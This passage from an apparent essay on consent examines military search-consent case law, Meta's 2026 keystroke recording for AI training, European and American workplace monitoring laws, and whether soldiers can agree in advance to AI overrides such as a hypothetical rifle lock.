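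Two years later the same court ruled against an Air Force officer, Major Larson, over a search of his office computer. Military rules presume that people have no privacy in government property unless it was issued for their personal use, and the defence did not rebut this, according to CAAFlog (2008), a blog on military justice. LexPlug's *United States v. Larson* adds that the court also relied on the banner and on the access that Larson's commander and the system administrators had to the computer.

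The judges in both cases mainly asked how much privacy the person could reasonably expect. This differs from asking whether the person freely agreed, because someone with no choice can still know they are being watched. A court applying this test to a sleep ring would probably consider that the army owned the ring and that its app displayed a warning, and might give little weight to whether Cole could have refused. But if the warning mentioned only safety, Cole could cite *Long* to argue that the warning did not let investigators search the readings for evidence of drinking.

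### Agreeing and giving in

Investigators may search a soldier's room or test a soldier's urine without other legal authority if the soldier consents. Military Rule of Evidence 314(e), reprinted in the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces' *United States v. Radvansky* (1996), requires that consent to be voluntary, and judges must look at all the circumstances. Soldiers can limit their consent and withdraw it at any time. "Mere submission to the color of authority", meaning giving in to someone who appears to have the right to insist, does not count as voluntary consent. The prosecution must show consent by clear and convincing evidence, whereas Appelbaum and colleagues presume that a choice was voluntary until someone shows otherwise.

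*United States v. White* (1988) is the case closest to a request to wear a sensor. An Air Force commander had heard that a senior airman was using drugs, and offered her "an opportunity to clear her name" by giving a urine sample. She asked what would happen if she refused. He said he would order her to provide one. By her account, he also said that security police could take her to the emergency room and have staff use a catheter. She signed the consent form, and the sample tested positive for cocaine.

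Judge Cox, writing for the military's highest court, compared the commander to a police officer who announces that he has a warrant. Disobeying the order would have been a crime, so "when the servicemember is given no option, what results is mere acquiescence, not consent." The threat was lawful, but the prosecution couldn't use the sample because it had relied only on the servicemember's consent.

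The airman didn't know that agreeing would leave her worse off than refusing. Air Force regulations barred the use of an ordered sample in a court-martial, but a voluntary sample could send her to prison. Cox suggested that the commander could have explained this difference, or asked for her consent without mentioning that he could order the test. The first suggestion would have given her a real choice. Under the second, a commander who keeps quiet about his power to order the test is in a better legal position than one who answers a question about it, which makes the law an awkward guide to ethics.

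Later decisions were less favorable to the service member who consented. In *Radvansky*, a master sergeant wearing a security police badge asked a 20-year-old airman with 14 months' service for a sample, and said the only alternative was possibly an order from the commander. The airman signed a form stating that he could refuse. The court found his consent voluntary because the sergeant had not threatened him and had brought the conversation back to whether he would agree. It listed age, education, experience, length of service, rank and knowledge of the right to refuse among the relevant circumstances. A dissenting judge wrote that the majority had underestimated "the coercive nature of rank structure in the military". According to the legal outline *Consent search in the military*, the court had upheld a man's consent in an earlier case, *United States v. Goudy*, although he said he took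 his commander's request as an implied order.

In *U.S. v. Wallace* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces adopted six factors for judging whether consent is voluntary. Investigators suspected a staff sergeant of sexual offences against a 15-year-old girl. He signed a form allowing them to search his home and computer, but when they began to carry the computer away, he told them they couldn't take it. They replied that they had to, as a matter of routine, and he said "Well, okay". The court decided that he had withdrawn his consent to the removal and then merely given in. It found that four of the six factors counted against voluntary consent, although one judge thought he had consented.

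To apply the list to monitoring, suppose Cole's company commander calls Cole into the office. The first sergeant, who is responsible for discipline, is also there. The commander holds out a ring and says, "I'd like you to wear this. It's up to you."

| Factor | The staff sergeant in *Wallace* | Cole and the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on liberty | Two investigators and his first sergeant escorted him home | Cole had to come and can't leave until dismissed, but can go back to work afterwards |
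| Coercion or intimidation | Several authority figures stood in his home and told him they had to take the computer | Nobody threatens Cole, but both people in the room can affect Cole's career |
| Awareness of the right to refuse | He probably didn't know he could withdraw his consent | "It's up to you" helps, if Cole believes it and knows the ring can come off later |
| Mental state | The court did not count this against his consent | Probably calm, unless Cole is already in trouble |
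| Advice from a lawyer | None | None, and few people would think of asking for it |
| Earlier violations of the person's rights | The court did not count this against his consent | None, unless someone has already made Cole wear a ring unlawfully |

A military court would probably accept Cole's consent. Cole has less rank and experience than the staff sergeant, but nobody has escorted Cole anywhere or claimed that the ring is compulsory. The Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals applied the same six factors in *Olson* and upheld a woman's consent to a search of her home, noting first that she had faced no restrictions on her liberty.

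Small changes in the facts could change the answer. If Cole asks what happens after a refusal, the commander says "then I'll order you to wear it" and Cole then agrees, *White* suggests that Cole has merely given in, though *Radvansky* makes that less certain. If the sergeant says that everyone routinely has to wear a ring and Cole says "well, okay", the facts are very close to those in *Wallace*. The answer could also change if Cole agrees, wears the ring for a month and then asks to take it off.

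The commander could easily improve several of the factors. The first sergeant could stay out of the room, and Cole could take the ring's terms away and reply later to someone outside the company, after talking to a lawyer or a chaplain. The commander could also state in writing that Cole may take the ring off at any time, and explain what the commander would do after a refusal. But the commander would still write or influence Cole's evaluations, a power the list covers only loosely under coercion.

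The courts developed these tests to decide what prosecutors may use as evidence, so they can help Cole only to a limited extent. In *Wallace* the staff sergeant's conviction stood because the court found that investigators would have got authorisation to search the computer anyway. And if a court decided that Cole had merely given in, the commander could still order the whole company to wear rings for safety. The decision would matter mainly if a prosecutor wanted to use the readings against Cole. Before answering, Cole would therefore need to know, as the airman in *White* did not, whether the army could use the data to punish someone who agreed to wear the ring, and whether it could do the same to someone who wore it under orders.

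## Can an employee freely agree to be monitored?

Unlike Cole, an employee can resign, but staying in a monitored job does not always mean agreeing to the monitoring. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried out a new kind of monitoring on employees who were probably better placed than most to find other work. Many of them stayed even though they plainly did not agree to it.

### Thirty minutes at a time

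In April 2026 Meta announced that it was installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take some screenshots. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the company wanted the data to teach its AI models how people use a computer, including simple things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta apparently wanted to build AI agents that could do office work on their own. A memo told staff that they could help just by doing their daily work.

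Meta said it would not use the data to monitor or evaluate anyone, according to heise's *After protests*. The programme was unusual because the software was supposed to learn how people in general use computers, without drawing conclusions about individuals. But it collected much the same data as ordinary surveillance. According to internal documents described in The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the software covered more than 200 applications and websites and might capture emails, chat messages and browsing history.

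Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, told staff there was "no option to opt out" of the company's mouse-tracking software on a company laptop. Employees worried that the software would pick up passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their own replacements. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that in May employees left flyers in meeting rooms, by vending machines and in the restrooms of several US offices, calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reported that more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. According to heise, some employees kept ignoring the request for their consent, which the company required, and some found a way to disable the software in their device settings.

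On June 2 the company made some concessions. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) described a memo in which Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for an exemption. He also promised that the recording would use less laptop battery power.

These changes did not make staying in the programme voluntary. The pause was for catching up on something personal, and recording resumed automatically afterwards. It helped employees who objected that Meta might read a message to their doctor, but not those who objected to training a replacement, because their objection was to the recording of ordinary work. Someone who wanted to avoid all recording would have had to pause 16 times in an eight-hour day, if the software allowed it, and would probably have stood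 out.

The exemptions reversed the usual order of consent, since employees had to ask for one and Meta decided whether to grant it. The reported grounds were handling sensitive content, bandwidth problems at home, and limited access to power in the field. They did not include simply not wanting to take part.

Meta's best reply is a reasonable defence of a right to monitor, but it doesn't show that anybody agreed to be monitored. The reply is that the laptops, the working hours and the work all belong to the company, and that anyone who dislikes the recording can work elsewhere. An employer doesn't need permission to keep the reports its staff write, and a record of how they wrote them is arguably much the same thing. But employees who joined before 2026 could not have weighed up the recording when they took their jobs. Resigning to avoid it would have meant giving up everything else about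 the job, in a year when Meta cut about 8,000 posts, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On Olsaretti's account, an engineer with savings and other offers may well stay voluntarily, but that is a choice to keep the job rather than agreement to the recording.

According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta halted the data collection after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. By mid-September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it, but indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back. Lawmakers have answered the question of whether an employer can make such a programme truly optional in three ways.

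### Consent that employers can't rely on

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, an employer may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, including consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The preamble adds that consent should not be a valid ground where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organization using their data.

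The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied this to work in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It reasoned that employees depend on their employer, so they are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing that it will count against them. The Board therefore concluded that consent cannot be the legal ground for most of what employers do with staff data. This applies even if no manager has threatened anybody. The Nuremberg judges' standard could be read as concerning either a person's position or what somebody does to them, and European regulators have in effect chosen the first reading.

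The Board does allow exceptions where refusing has no bad consequences at all. In its example, a film crew is coming to shoot in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who does mind gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Consent works here because the employer doesn't need any particular person to agree and the filming lasts only a few days. Operation Whitecoat met the first of these conditions, since it could go ahead without any particular volunteer. German law is slightly more generous and treats consent as more likely to be free if the employee gains something by it or if both sides want the same thing, as when a firm lets staff use its computers privately and checks the computers for misuse.

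In a 2017 opinion, the Board's predecessor said that an employer could give its staff fitness trackers that record their steps, heart rate and sleep, but that only the employee should see the data. It reasoned that employees are not really free to agree to share health information with an employer. It thought it would be unlawful even for an outside company to collect the data and pass on only general trends. So a European office worker in Cole's position could keep the sleep ring, but the manager would not get the scores.

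In the leading enforcement case, which did not involve sensors, the Greek data protection authority fined a Greek company in the PwC accounting group €150,000 in July 2019 for asking its employees to consent to its use of their personal data. The company had other legal grounds for most of this use, such as carrying out the employment contract and obeying the law, and would have continued whatever the employees said. The authority found that asking had given them a false impression of choice. It also objected that the company had employees sign a statement that the data were relevant to their jobs, which shifted onto them a judgment that the employer had to make and defend.

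Judge Cox found the same fault in *White*, where an Air Force commander asked for a urine sample that he was ready to order. The American court threw out the evidence but left commanders free to ask for consent, whereas the Greek regulator treated it as an offence to ask at all when the answer would make no difference.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority fined a company €725,000 for scanning its employees' fingerprints to record attendance. The company couldn't show that the employees had consented, and several had felt obliged to give their prints. Under the GDPR, the employer has to prove that consent was valid, so doubts about whether an employee agreed freely count against the employer.

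One may object that the rule is patronising because it ignores employees who would be happy to share their sleep data, perhaps in the hope of a better shift. The regulators could fairly answer that these employees can still show their manager a bad night's score. But employees who sleep well can show their scores too, which could start the kind of unraveling that exposed the ten soldiers' scores.

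A more serious problem is that refusing to accept consent doesn't stop the monitoring. An employer may still monitor staff on another legal ground, most often that its legitimate interest outweighs theirs. Employees can object, but the employer can overrule them if its reasons are strong enough. A European employee may therefore be no more able to veto monitoring than an American one. But the European employer must give reasons for monitoring and defend them to a regulator, and can't rely on signed consent instead. In heise's judgment, Meta would have faced significant legal hurdles in Europe. Even its American programme may have raised questions under European law, since The Next Web reported that it was collecting considerably more data about EU employees than Meta had acknowledged.

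### Reading emotions at work

The EU bans one kind of workplace monitoring even when employees consent to it. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawmakers had two main reasons for the ban. They doubted that the technology works, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person may do so differently from day to day. They also thought the imbalance of power at work made such systems especially intrusive. The first reason would justify a ban even if employees were free to refuse. The second explains why the ban covers offices and classrooms but not, for example, a shop that infers emotions from its customers' faces,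 although other rules apply there.

The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it does not cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the text of their emails. The Act also does not treat pain and fatigue as emotions, so the ban does not stop employers from installing a camera that detects when a truck driver is falling asleep. A European Burger King could probably count how often a cashier says "please", because that only requires detecting words. Judging the cashier's tone of voice, as the company hopes to do in the United States, might well break the ban.

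Employers might try to use the exception for medical reasons by presenting mood tracking as care for their staff. The European Commission largely ruled this out in its February 2025 guidelines, which interpret the exception narrowly and do not allow employers to use emotion recognition to monitor general stress levels or detect burnout. The AI Act would not help Cole, because it does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

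### Notice and signatures

American law, by contrast, mostly treats an employee who knew about the monitoring as having accepted it. There is no general federal law on workplace monitoring. The closest is the federal wiretap law, which Congress extended to electronic communications in 1986. It forbids intercepting other people's calls and messages, but makes an exception if one party has given prior consent. The employee can be that party, and courts are willing to infer consent from the circumstances. A person who uses a phone line after hearing that the company records it has usually consented.

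An employee who agrees to some monitoring may not have agreed to all of it. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court considered the case of a saleswoman in Alabama whose employer had told staff that it monitored sales calls, but would listen to personal calls only long enough to find out what they were. A friend called Watkins during a lunch break to talk about her job interview with another firm, and a supervisor listened in. The court held that Watkins had consented only to the policy, and that knowing the company was able to listen to any call did not amount to consent.

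The judges carefully considered the scope of Watkins's consent, but they did not ask whether she could have refused the policy and kept her job. An employer that wants to monitor more can write a broader policy.

Some states require employers to notify employees of monitoring but not to get their consent. Since 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use to tell new employees in writing, get a signed or electronic acknowledgement, and post the notice where staff can see it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar, older laws. An advantage of these laws is that nobody claims the employee has a choice.

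Illinois has a stricter law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand or eye. Before collecting any of these, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a "written release". If the company breaks these rules, the people affected can sue for $1,000 each, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, without having to prove any other harm.

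White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its staff scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued because the company had not asked for her consent until 2018, ten years after Illinois began requiring it. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The state legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once.

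But in employment, the Act's definition of a written release includes one that the employee signs "as a condition of employment". An employer in Illinois can therefore tell a cashier to sign or look for another job, and the signature is valid. Cothron claimed that White Castle had failed to collect these signatures, which it could have required. European regulators, by contrast, fine employers for collecting signatures this way.

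The Illinois rule still does some good. An employer has to decide what it is collecting and how long it will keep it, and put that in writing. Corrin Kearney didn't know that much about the Domino's driving app. The large sums at stake may also persuade some employers that they don't need fingerprints. But the law only protects employees' knowledge and doesn't make them any freer to refuse.

### The price of saying no

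One part of American law does require employees to be free to refuse, and regulators have struggled to say what that means. The Americans with Disabilities Act stops employers from questioning staff about their health unless the job requires it, but it allows "voluntary" medical examinations and questions as part of an employee health programme. A similar law on genetic information, which includes family medical history, also exempts voluntary programmes.

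Many US employers run such programmes. Staff answer questions about their health, and may have their blood pressure and cholesterol measured, in return for cheaper health insurance. For years the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces both laws, held that a programme was voluntary only if the employer neither required people to join nor penalised those who did not. In 2016 it issued new rules under which a programme could still be voluntary if refusing cost an employee up to 30% of the total price of insurance cover for one person.

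AARP, which represents older Americans, sued. Its members are more likely than younger workers to have conditions they would rather not reveal. It argued that the penalty averaged around $1,800 a year, or about two months' rent, and that low-paid workers could not afford to refuse.

In *AARP v. EEOC*, decided in August 2017, Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington found that the EEOC had not justified its 30% figure. The agency had taken it from another law, which limits the rewards that health insurance plans may offer in some wellness programmes. That law is meant to stop insurers from discriminating against people in poor health and doesn't require programmes to be voluntary, so the EEOC couldn't tell from its limit whether people could refuse. The agency had also claimed, without data or analysis, that 30% was reasonable given insurance prices at the time. It had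 not seriously considered that the same sum puts more pressure on people with less money.

Bates accepted that "voluntary" could have more than one meaning and left the agency to choose one and defend it. He did not rule that a 30% penalty is coercive. When the agency showed no sign of acting quickly, he struck down the 30% provisions from the start of 2019. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed to allow only trivial rewards for most programmes, such as a water bottle or a small gift card. It withdrew the proposal within weeks, after a change of president, which left employers without a numerical limit. Yale University charged employees $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they did not take part in its programme, and some of them sued. Yale settled the case in 2022 for $1.29 million, so no court decided whether the charge was too high.

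The case shows how little the difference between a reward and a penalty can matter. Suppose cover costs $6,000 a year and the employer gives participants a $1,800 discount. Wertheimer would call that an offer. But if the employer had first raised everyone's contribution by $1,800 to reach $6,000, participants would pay what they always paid and the others would pay more, which is a threat on Nozick's baseline. The payslips look the same in both cases, so an employee who joined after the change could not tell which it was.

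Income matters too, as Bates noted. A $1,800 penalty is 6% of a $30,000 salary but 0.6% of a $300,000 salary. On Olsaretti's account, a fixed percentage of the price of insurance therefore can't separate voluntary cases from non-voluntary ones, although a percentage of pay might come closer.

The same questions will arise with AI monitoring whenever an employer offers a discount for wearing a ring or watch. In December 2024 the EEOC warned employers that using a wearable device to collect information about a person's physical or mental condition may legally count as a medical examination. If it does, an employer that wants everyone to wear the device must show that the job requires it or make the programme voluntary, and it is now unclear what counts as voluntary.

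### Limits that a signature can't lift

A third way is to limit the monitoring itself, so that it matters less whether the employee agreed. The EU's ban on reading emotions is one example. An earlier American example is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which forbids most private employers to require, request or even suggest that an employee take a lie detector test. It has exceptions, including for some security firms and certain theft investigations. Employees cannot sign away this protection except to settle a legal claim.

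Banning the request protects people in a way that a right to refuse does not. If an employer could ask for volunteers after a theft, an innocent employee who dreaded the machine would look guilty by declining. The drawback is that an innocent employee can't clear their name at the employer's invitation either. Congress evidently thought this acceptable for a device whose accuracy was in doubt. California has a similar rule for certain places, barring employers from recording staff in restrooms and changing rooms without a court order.

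California legislators have been trying to extend this approach to AI. In 2025 they passed SB 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad and would cover even harmless software. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026. Such bills would regulate what an employer does with a score, whether or not the worker agreed to be scored.

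California's privacy agency wrote rules that took effect on January 1, 2026. The state's privacy law already covered employees of larger businesses. From January 1, 2027, a business that uses software to replace all or most human judgment in decisions about hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal must tell people beforehand and let them opt out. The law also forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights. On paper, this is one of the few American rules that let someone refuse automated scoring and keep the job.

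The opt-out has wide exceptions. A business need not offer it if people can appeal to a human being with the authority to change the decision. Hiring and work allocation are also exempt, provided that the system does its job and does not discriminate. And the rules apply only where the software largely replaces a person in making the decision, so they do not cover a manager who considers a driver's score before writing the driver up. This limit may be right, since it pushes employers to have a responsible person decide on any punishment, but the driver still has to be monitored and scored.

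Britain is considering something similar but has not decided how far to go. In *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from July 8 to September 30, the UK government asked whether monitoring technology at work needs new rules. It cited a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, compared with one in five employers in research from 2023. These were different surveys, so the real increase may be smaller or larger. Other estimates range from 20% to 85%, and it seems they vary mostly because people define monitoring differently.

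British data protection law still closely follows the GDPR, and the privacy regulator advises employers that consent is usually the wrong basis for monitoring. Employers must already assess the risks of intrusive monitoring before they start. The consultation sets out eight principles of good practice, which include explaining the purpose, choosing the least intrusive method and keeping a human in charge of decisions. Individual consent is not one of them. The nearest is "worker engagement and voice", which means talking to staff or their representatives, and the government offered three ways of encouraging it:

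- A statutory code of practice would set standards. Nobody could sue over a breach of the code alone, but an employee who won a case for, say, unfair dismissal could receive up to 25% more if the employer had unreasonably ignored it.
- A legal duty would make employers consult and negotiate with a union or elected representatives before introducing monitoring, with a view to agreement. If the talks failed, the employer could still go ahead.
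- Guidance alone would be the quickest to write and update, and the easiest to ignore.

The governing party's plan originally promised the duty, but the consultation leaves open the option of doing nothing if the evidence does not show a clear problem.

The UK government explains well why the duty to consult would be hard to write. Employers already have to consult staff about mass redundancies, but a redundancy happens once, whereas monitoring tends to arrive through pilots, updates and new features, and it is unclear which of these should trigger a new consultation. A badly written duty would miss changes like the update that let Cole's ring detect drinking, while one that covered every update would exhaust both sides. The code has a different weakness. It would work mainly through claims such as unfair dismissal, which only employees in the strict legal sense can bring. That excludes many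 people in less secure work, and the government says monitoring is especially common in ride-hailing and delivery.

### What a free choice would take

Some employers may sincerely want to ask for consent properly, but they can't learn how from notice or a ban. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) examines the problem through six sessions of about 90 minutes with 15 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and India. The participants imagined that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work computer and a wearable sensor and tells people about their wellbeing. Using it is optional, though managers encourage it.

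The groups judged Amellio by FRIES, Planned Parenthood's test for sexual consent, under which consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. This is a demanding standard for the workplace, since a person can properly consent to a contract without enthusiasm, as some participants said. One compared it to using Facebook, which they didn't trust but found useful enough to put up with. Employees may also feign enthusiasm if a manager looks for it.

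The other four parts fit the workplace better, and Meta's arrangement after June 2 does badly on them.

| Part of the test | Meta's programme after June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Freely given | No. The software ran by default, and the company decided who was exempt |
| Reversible | For 30 minutes at a time |
| Informed | In part. Staff knew the purpose, but not that colleagues across the company could reach the data |
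| Enthusiastic | Clearly not, for the people who signed the petition |
| Specific | Barely. People could keep some personal moments out of the recording, but had no general right to choose what it took |

Amellio is officially optional, so it is a better guide to what would happen if Meta brought its programme back as an optional one. Participants still doubted that they could refuse. Some thought they would agree to avoid disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. The researchers showed them a clearer consent form with more detailed choices, but one participant still felt that their agreement was assumed from the beginning. To make refusing easier, the researchers also suggested a meeting in which the employee could raise concerns with a manager and one of the app's developers, but this would have required people to explain themselves to the manager they were afraid of. One participant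 described it as "outing yourself as someone with concerns", and another, who is autistic, had worries about the app that they would never tell a manager.

One software developer thought it would be fine to offer Amellio to the whole staff, and coercive only to single somebody out. This is plausible up to a point, because a request to everyone is less personal, but Cole's sergeant also asked the whole platoon.

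The most useful suggestions concerned what the employer finds out. One participant said that managers should not know who had signed up. This is hard to ensure because, as another participant noted, the company might still see from its own network who had clicked on the app, even if the app encrypted everything. Participants also wanted employers to ask people to opt in, promise not to penalize those who refused, and give them time to decide. Some wanted an outside body to check that employers kept these promises. One proposed that an employer who cared about employees' health could give each of them $500 to spend on it without asking what they bought. That would remove the need for consent and show whether the employer was interested in employees' health or in their data.

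The study's 15 participants, nearly all well educated and most working in technology, gave their opinions about a hypothetical app. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that more typical workers may see things differently. Warehouse staff would probably know less about the software and have more to lose by refusing it, so the groups are more likely to have understated the difficulty of consenting freely than exaggerated it. The study can't show how many people would agree under pressure. Its findings fit Bohns and Schlund's later evidence that people who ask for consent overestimate how well informed the other person feels.

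If Meta followed this advice, it could probably run a version of its programme that people joined freely. The software would be off until an employee turned it on, managers couldn't see who had, and volunteers could leave at any time without giving a reason. Meta might pay volunteers for the extra value of their data, as one participant in the focus groups wanted. The programme could still work if some employees refused, because Meta needs examples of people using dropdown menus, but not from everybody.

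Even then, consent would settle only part of what employees objected to. It could protect their passwords and private messages but not their jobs, because an agent trained on the keystrokes of a few thousand volunteers would also compete with the people who had declined. Individual choice does little to address that complaint. The employees seem to have understood this, since they signed a petition and, in Britain, began to organise a union.

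## Can someone agree in advance to be overridden by an AI?

An override usually leaves no time to argue, whereas Meta's employees could argue about the recording software while it ran. The collision-avoidance system in the F-16 fighter takes over with less than a second to spare, and a system that stopped a soldier from shooting a civilian would have to work about as fast. Anyone who agrees to an override therefore has to agree beforehand, which they could do when they join, deploy or switch the system on.

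To compare these moments, suppose that Cole's platoon goes to war with rifles that have a lock. Software on a drone overhead sorts the people below into fighters and civilians, and the rifles will not fire at anyone it marks as a civilian. Probasco and Jang imagined a drone at My Lai, and this imaginary lock only adds the power to stop soldiers from firing.

### Joining

Cole enlisted voluntarily, knowing that soldiers follow orders and sometimes die. On one view, that settles the matter, because volunteers accept whatever service brings. In *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?* (2020), Sahar Latheef, who works for Australia's Department of Defence, and Adam Henschke, who writes on ethics and security, defend a careful version of this view. They discuss devices that might sharpen a soldier's attention or judgment, such as headsets that stimulate the brain.

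They suggest that enlisting may be a broad consent, in which people agree to give up some later chances to consent. They draw on the idea that soldiers sign an "unlimited liability contract", under which there is no limit to the sacrifice the army can lawfully order. They say it would be absurd to join up and then complain that the commander is bossy. They think soldiers also have much less freedom to refuse a temporary, non-invasive device that helps them make better decisions in combat.

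Even if Cole has agreed to risk death, Cole may not have agreed to a rifle lock. A soldier who receives an order decides to carry it out, and has a duty to refuse if it is clearly unlawful, but the lock works regardless of what Cole decides. A promise to obey doesn't obviously include agreeing to be overridden, just as agreeing to follow a doctor's advice doesn't include agreeing to be held down.

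The enlistment contract is also a poor guide to what Cole accepted. People consent to something as they understand it, and at 18, Cole could not have described the lock. Defenders of broad consent can fairly reply that recruits expect new equipment of a familiar kind, and that nobody asks their permission before replacing a radio. But American law does not treat enlistment as consent to everything. Congress requires either a soldier's consent or a president's waiver before the military can give that soldier an unapproved drug.

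Congress and the armed forces can also change the rules while Cole is serving, and Cole can neither renegotiate nor resign. Re-enlisting for another four years after a year with the lock is much better evidence of consent, because Cole would know what the lock does and could have gone home instead. Even then, a sergeant two years short of a pension has a strong reason to stay that is unrelated to the lock.

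Latheef and Henschke concede that their argument is much weaker for conscripts, who never agreed to serve, and for recruits whose poverty or lack of education the military exploited. If voluntary enlistment were the only justification for the lock, an army with both volunteers and conscripts could lock only the volunteers' rifles. Nobody would design the system that way, because civilians need the same protection from both groups.

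Another possible justification is paternalism, or overriding people for their own good. Latheef and Henschke cite a 2008 article by Jessica Wolfendale and Steve Clarke, on paternalism, consent and experimental drugs in the military, among the works that support treating soldiers' consent differently from patients'. Armies are paternalistic about helmets and sleep, and recruits can expect this. Paternalism might justify a system that stops Cole from driving off a cliff, but it cannot justify the lock, which protects other people and may put Cole in more danger.

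Employers can make a parallel argument. A delivery company might fit its vans with a device that slows them when software judges the road too wet. If a driver who dislikes the device keeps coming to work, the company concludes that the driver has accepted it. The argument is stronger here than in the army, because the driver can lawfully leave. But, as with Meta's recording software, staying may show only that someone wants to keep the job. In 1748, David Hume mocked the similar argument that citizens consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

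Staying in the job is stronger evidence that a driver accepts a speed-limiting device if the company explained the device before the driver started, or if the driver has turned down a comparable job without one. It is very weak evidence if the device was added in an update last week. A driver who has clearly accepted the device has agreed only to a lower speed on wet roads. If the company later uses it to stop drivers from taking unplanned breaks, it needs to ask again.

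### Deploying

By the time the platoon deploys, the army can tell its soldiers what the lock will block and how long they will carry it. That removes most of the vagueness, but the soldiers may still be unable to refuse.

Countries differ in how far they let soldiers act on their own judgment. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (Grimal and Pollard, 2021) compares two officers who believed that the Iraq war was unlawful. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy in 2006. He failed to persuade a court and left with the worst administrative discharge an officer can receive. A German major refused to work on a NATO computer project that might have supported the war. In 2005 a German court acquitted him and allowed him to seek a different task, because the constitution protected his freedom of conscience. An American who objected to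 deploying with an AI overseer would probably be in Watada's position, so agreeing to deploy would show little more than obedience.

Suppose instead that the army offers a real choice. Cole could spend the war at a supply depot, with no effect on promotion, but chooses to go with the platoon. Months later Cole aims at a man on a roof and the rifle locks. Cole wants to fire and says so. It isn't clear whether Cole's earlier agreement still counts.

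The classic story about binding one's future self is in Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he asked for release. When he heard the song he did ask, and they tied him tighter. Most readers think the crew did the right thing. The song had distorted his judgment, he had proposed the arrangement himself, and it ended once the ship had passed the Sirens.

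Latheef and Henschke mention a similar idea from debates about advance directives, which are instructions for medical care in case a person can no longer decide. On this view, a person's earlier self has authority over the present one only if the earlier self was far more capable of self-government. A soldier out of control with rage might fit that description. A soldier who is merely tired or frightened does not, and may know more than when they signed the form. Cole, for example, can see a detonator in the man's hand, whereas Ulysses at the mast had learned nothing that should have changed his mind.

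Consent can be valid even when it can't be withdrawn for a time, although researchers must let volunteers leave a study at any time and European employers must let staff withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. A patient under anaesthetic cannot change their mind, yet their earlier consent authorises the operation. But the patient could have backed out until the anaesthetic took effect, the operation lasts only a few hours, and the patient is not refusing anything while it goes on. If the patient woke up and told the surgeon to stop, the earlier consent would not be enough to justify continuing.

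Cole is awake and refusing. The agreement still matters, because Cole knew about the lock and has less reason to complain than someone who did not. But it looks more like a promise than like permission, since Cole has now withdrawn permission. People can normally break a promise and face the consequences, and the lock prevents this. A defender of the lock would say that it should, since a promise Ulysses could have broken would have been useless to him. That is a good answer for people who fear their own future judgment and ask to be bound, but a much weaker one if the institution proposed the binding and the soldier went along with it.

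Letting people choose more often would help. If soldiers could hand back the rifle after each patrol and do other work without penalty, their agreement would bind them for no more than a day or so.

The same distinction applies to medical treatment. *Informed consent, military medical enhancement, and autonomous AI systems* (Miletić, 2020) describes an imagined Praetor Suit, which would monitor a soldier's body and mind, report to medical experts, and give treatment without waiting for them. Agreeing beforehand that the suit may treat a wound while you are unconscious is like agreeing to surgery. Giving a calming drug to a soldier who was awake and didn't want it would be much closer to the lock.

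### Switching on

Auto GCAS, the F-16's collision-avoidance system, is the best real example of an override that people have accepted. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force Magazine. The Air Force had already tried six warning systems without changing the accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and pilots who found the warnings annoying ignored them or switched them off.

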